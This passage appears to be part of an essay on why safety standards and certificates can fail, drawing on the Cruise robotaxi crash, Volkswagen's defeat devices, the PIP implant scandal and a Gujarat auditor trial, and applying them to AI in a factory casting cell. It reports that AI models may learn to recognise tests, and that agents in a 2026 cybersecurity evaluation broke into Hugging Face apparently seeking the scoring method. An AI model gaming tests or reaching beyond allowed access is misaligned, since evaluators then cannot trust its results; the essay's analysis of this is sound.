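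On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to move out of traffic after a side impact, which normally makes sense. The car dragged her about 20 feet, and might have gone up to 100 feet if it hadn't detected a slipping wheel. She survived with severe injuries.

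The Cruise crash is relevant because investigators found no hardware or software failure. Braking, pulling over and connecting to a remote operator all worked, but in the wrong order. The operators connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already moving again. California had given Cruise permits to operate, but the investigators did not examine whether the company's safety engineering met any standard, so the crash does not show that a system can meet a standard and still be unsafe.

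A factory could make the same mistake with the casting robot. Suppose the integrator programs the arm to return to its starting position after every stop, so that it doesn't block the conveyor. If the arm has pinned a worker against the bench, it will drag the worker with it as it returns. Someone who tests the stop and the return separately will find that both work.

ISO 21448, which Koopman cites in his analysis, already covers harm from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough. But its method only works if engineers think of the scenario or come across it. Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have kept track of the pedestrian. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that after hitting a pedestrian, the car could have waited for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. This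 precaution was simpler and didn't require anyone to predict this crash.

### Designing for the test

Unlike Boeing and Cruise, Volkswagen intended its product to behave as it did. From the 2009 model year, it sold American customers diesel cars that switched their emissions controls fully on only during an official test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a total of about 590,000 vehicles by 2016. Software can easily recognise a laboratory test because the car follows a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers while the steering wheel barely moves. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

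Every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the EPA, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen obtained certificates for cars that met the emissions limits in the laboratory.

The EPA had seen a similar case before the Volkswagen scandal. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes how makers of truck engines in the 1990s programmed them to meet emissions limits at the speeds and loads that the EPA tested. After long periods of highway driving, the engines switched to a mode that saved fuel and polluted more. The trucks emitted more than a million tons of excess nitrogen oxides, and in 1998 the makers agreed to pay $83 million. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the EPA could have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal.

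They see this as a general weakness of performance requirements, because manufacturers who can choose their own method can also aim only for the test result. This doesn't have to involve fraud. For example, if an integrator knows where the tester will place the force-measuring device, the cheapest way to pass is to pad the arm only there.

Volkswagen's cars passed the emissions test but didn't comply with American law, which banned "defeat devices", meaning anything that bypasses or disables required emissions controls. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Regulators have also made the tests harder for cars to detect. The EPA announced screening for defeat devices a week after it accused Volkswagen, and since 2017 the EU has tested new car models on the road as well as in the laboratory.

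### Why fixed tests wear out faster for AI

An AI developer can fit a product to a test without writing any deceptive software. Suppose a standard requires the casting cell's camera network to detect the worker in at least 92% of 400 difficult images, and the network's true detection rate for such images is 90%. The network has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer trains 20 versions that are all equally good and make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 90%. The developer can then submit that version, although it is no better at detecting workers than the other 19.

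The problem gets worse if the developer can see which images each version missed. The developer can then add similar images to the training data, and the score will probably improve more than the network's ability to detect workers in the factory. After a few years of this, nearly every product may pass, as nearly every new car did in the older crash tests, but without a similar gain in safety.

The most capable AI models, as well as their developers, may adapt to a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a test, but a model can learn to do so in training if that earns it higher scores. Some AI agents also look for information about how they are graded. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of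 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for the scoring method, not the answers. If a model has information about how it will be scored, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Assessors can respond by keeping the test questions secret and replacing them often, but manufacturers need to know what a standard requires and should be able to repeat the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and the pass mark but have the assessor collect new images each time and allow only one attempt. The developer in the example would then be back to a 10% chance of passing by luck. However, new images cost money, and they don't help if a model can detect that it is being tested.

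### Changes after approval

Even an honest result applies only to the version that the assessor tested. In August 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on diesel cars with a "temperature window", software that weakens the emissions controls in cold weather. Reuters' *Volkswagen liable for defeat devices, top EU court rules* (2025) explains that carmakers installed such devices either during production or through later software updates, so an approved car could get the device after leaving the factory. The court decided that an approval doesn't free a manufacturer from liability for an unlawful device (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability*, 2025). The Brussels Times' *Dieselgate* adds that this applies no matter when the manufacturer installed the device.

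An engineer reviewing an update to ordinary software can compare the old code with the new and concentrate on the lines that changed. Retraining a neural network can change almost all of its numbers at once, so the only practical check is to compare what the two versions do. Suppose the camera network in the casting cell missed the worker in 20 of 10,000 stored images, and a retrained version misses only 12, but 9 of those 12 show kneeling workers that the old version detected. An assessor who compared only the totals would approve the retrained version, even though it is more dangerous in a factory where people often kneel to pick up castings.

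Rules can deal with some of this. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider can describe the expected changes and have them assessed with the original system. For example, the camera's maker could plan to retrain the network monthly on images from the same cell and reject any version that misses workers the previous one detected. This doesn't cover unplanned changes. If someone discovers a security hole in the camera, the factory may have to choose between running the robot with a known weakness and installing an update that nobody has assessed.

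### Who pays the assessor?

Most certificates depend on an assessor whom the manufacturer chooses and pays. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

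PIP's implants did not meet the requirements, so the failure was in the certification. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times in ten years, always with advance notice, and never inspected an implant or the company's business records. Invoices might have revealed that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. But the court held that the law did not generally require a notified body, such as TÜV Rheinland, to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records unless it had evidence of a problem. A notified body could therefore do everything the law required and still miss the fraud.

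TÜV Rheinland has said that PIP deceived it too, and one scandal can't show whether the usual payment arrangement makes assessors less careful. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence. Factories there with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, while the other plants kept the old system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

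| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, on average about 24,000 rupees ($480) | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineers from independent colleges repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

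The old price of an audit was less than it would have cost to take all the measurements at most plants, so some auditors had probably made up their figures. To check, the researchers also had independent engineers repeat readings at plants under the old system. The limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

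Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they too made fewer false reports under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

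Some false reporting continued under the new system, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

This seems to be an argument for better-paid, independent assessors rather than against standards, and the EU has already moved in that direction. Since PIP, it has required notified bodies to visit makers of medical devices unannounced at least once every five years. But safeguards written into the rules can fail in practice. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors needed a new licence every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

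Gujarat's checks also had an advantage that many AI audits lack, because an engineer could return to the same chimney, measure the same pollutant and compare the two numbers. If an AI auditor reports that a company's managers take risk seriously, a second auditor can disagree without showing that the first was wrong.

### Did the unsafe products really conform?

Defenders of standards could also argue that, in most of these cases, the system didn't meet the requirements. ISO 12100 requires designers to identify a machine's reasonably foreseeable hazards. If a machine then injures someone in a foreseeable way, its designer must have missed a hazard, so the machine never conformed. By the same reasoning, the 737 MAX didn't meet the FAA's rule on alerts, since it was foreseeable that several alerts would go off together.

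This reading of the rules may well be correct, and it can help an injured person in court. It is much less useful to a factory deciding whether to buy a robot, because the factory has only a certificate and would learn that it was wrong only after someone got hurt. If every foreseeable accident proves that the product didn't conform, conforming products are safe by definition, and no accident record could count against the standard.

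The duty to consider every hazard is also hard to check. The table compares it with a narrow requirement for the same casting cell.

| | Narrow requirement | Open-ended requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The light curtain shall be at least 928 mm from the hazard zone | The integrator shall identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards |
| Check | Measure the stopping time and the distance | Read the risk assessment and look for anything missing |
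| Agreement between inspectors | Within a few millimetres | Depends on their experience and imagination |
| Hazard it can miss | A worker who runs | In principle none, but in practice any that nobody thinks of |

An inspector can estimate how many unknown hazards are missing from the risk assessment by having a second team assess the cell without seeing the first team's list. Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards and the second finds 35, with 28 on both lists. The second team has found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70%. If it has also found 70% of all the hazards, the total is 35 / 0.70 = 50. Together the teams have found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47, so about three are still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

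The estimate requires a second full assessment, and it doesn't show what the three hazards are or whether any of them could kill someone. It is also likely to be too low, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. For example, two teams that had both read Boeing's assumption about pilots might have agreed on almost everything and concluded that nothing was missing.

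### What it costs to enforce an open-ended rule

European emissions law contains both kinds of requirement. A diesel car must stay below a limit in a set laboratory test, and it must not contain a defeat device. At the time, the laboratory test took about 20 minutes of driving. The English High Court needed a ten-week trial and three weeks of further submissions to decide whether 20 sample vehicles contained defeat devices. Its judgment runs to 369 pages, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). The judge, Cockerill (2026), said the law defines a defeat device "less than helpfully".

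About 1.6 million people had brought the claims. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road, according to a summary of the High Court's judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). The owners argued that software which weakened the emissions controls outside the test was a defeat device. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), the manufacturers replied that their controls could legitimately work differently in some conditions. For example, the law allowed exceptions to protect the engine from damage.

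In July 2026, the court rejected most of the owners' allegations. It held that a defeat device must sense that the car is being tested and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better in the test. Controls that were merely less effective on the road did not meet this definition. But the court found against a temperature device in some Mercedes cars and a fuel injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. It also said that most of the allegations would have failed under a broader definition, partly because the tests were difficult to interpret. More of the devices would have been unlawful under that definition, however, including some in cars from every main manufacturer in the trial.

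Leigh Day (2026), a law firm that represents owners, says the judge chose not to follow several decisions of the EU's highest court, so the law in Britain now differs from that in much of Europe. The firm plans to seek permission to appeal. For now, cars with the same software could be lawful in Britain and unlawful in Germany, even though both countries started from the same text.

The ban on defeat devices was still worth having. If the law had contained only the laboratory limit, Volkswagen's software would have been a legal way to pass. An open-ended rule lets authorities act when a company finds a trick that nobody had thought to prohibit, but buyers can't use it to find out beforehand which cars contain such a trick.

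Committees can reduce the problem by adding a narrow requirement whenever an accident reveals a new hazard. After the Cruise crash, for example, a standard could require a driverless car that has hit someone to stay still until a remote operator confirms that nobody is underneath. An assessor could test this in a few minutes with a dummy. But a car that passed could still drive away with a passenger's coat caught in the door, because the requirement applies only after the car has hit someone.
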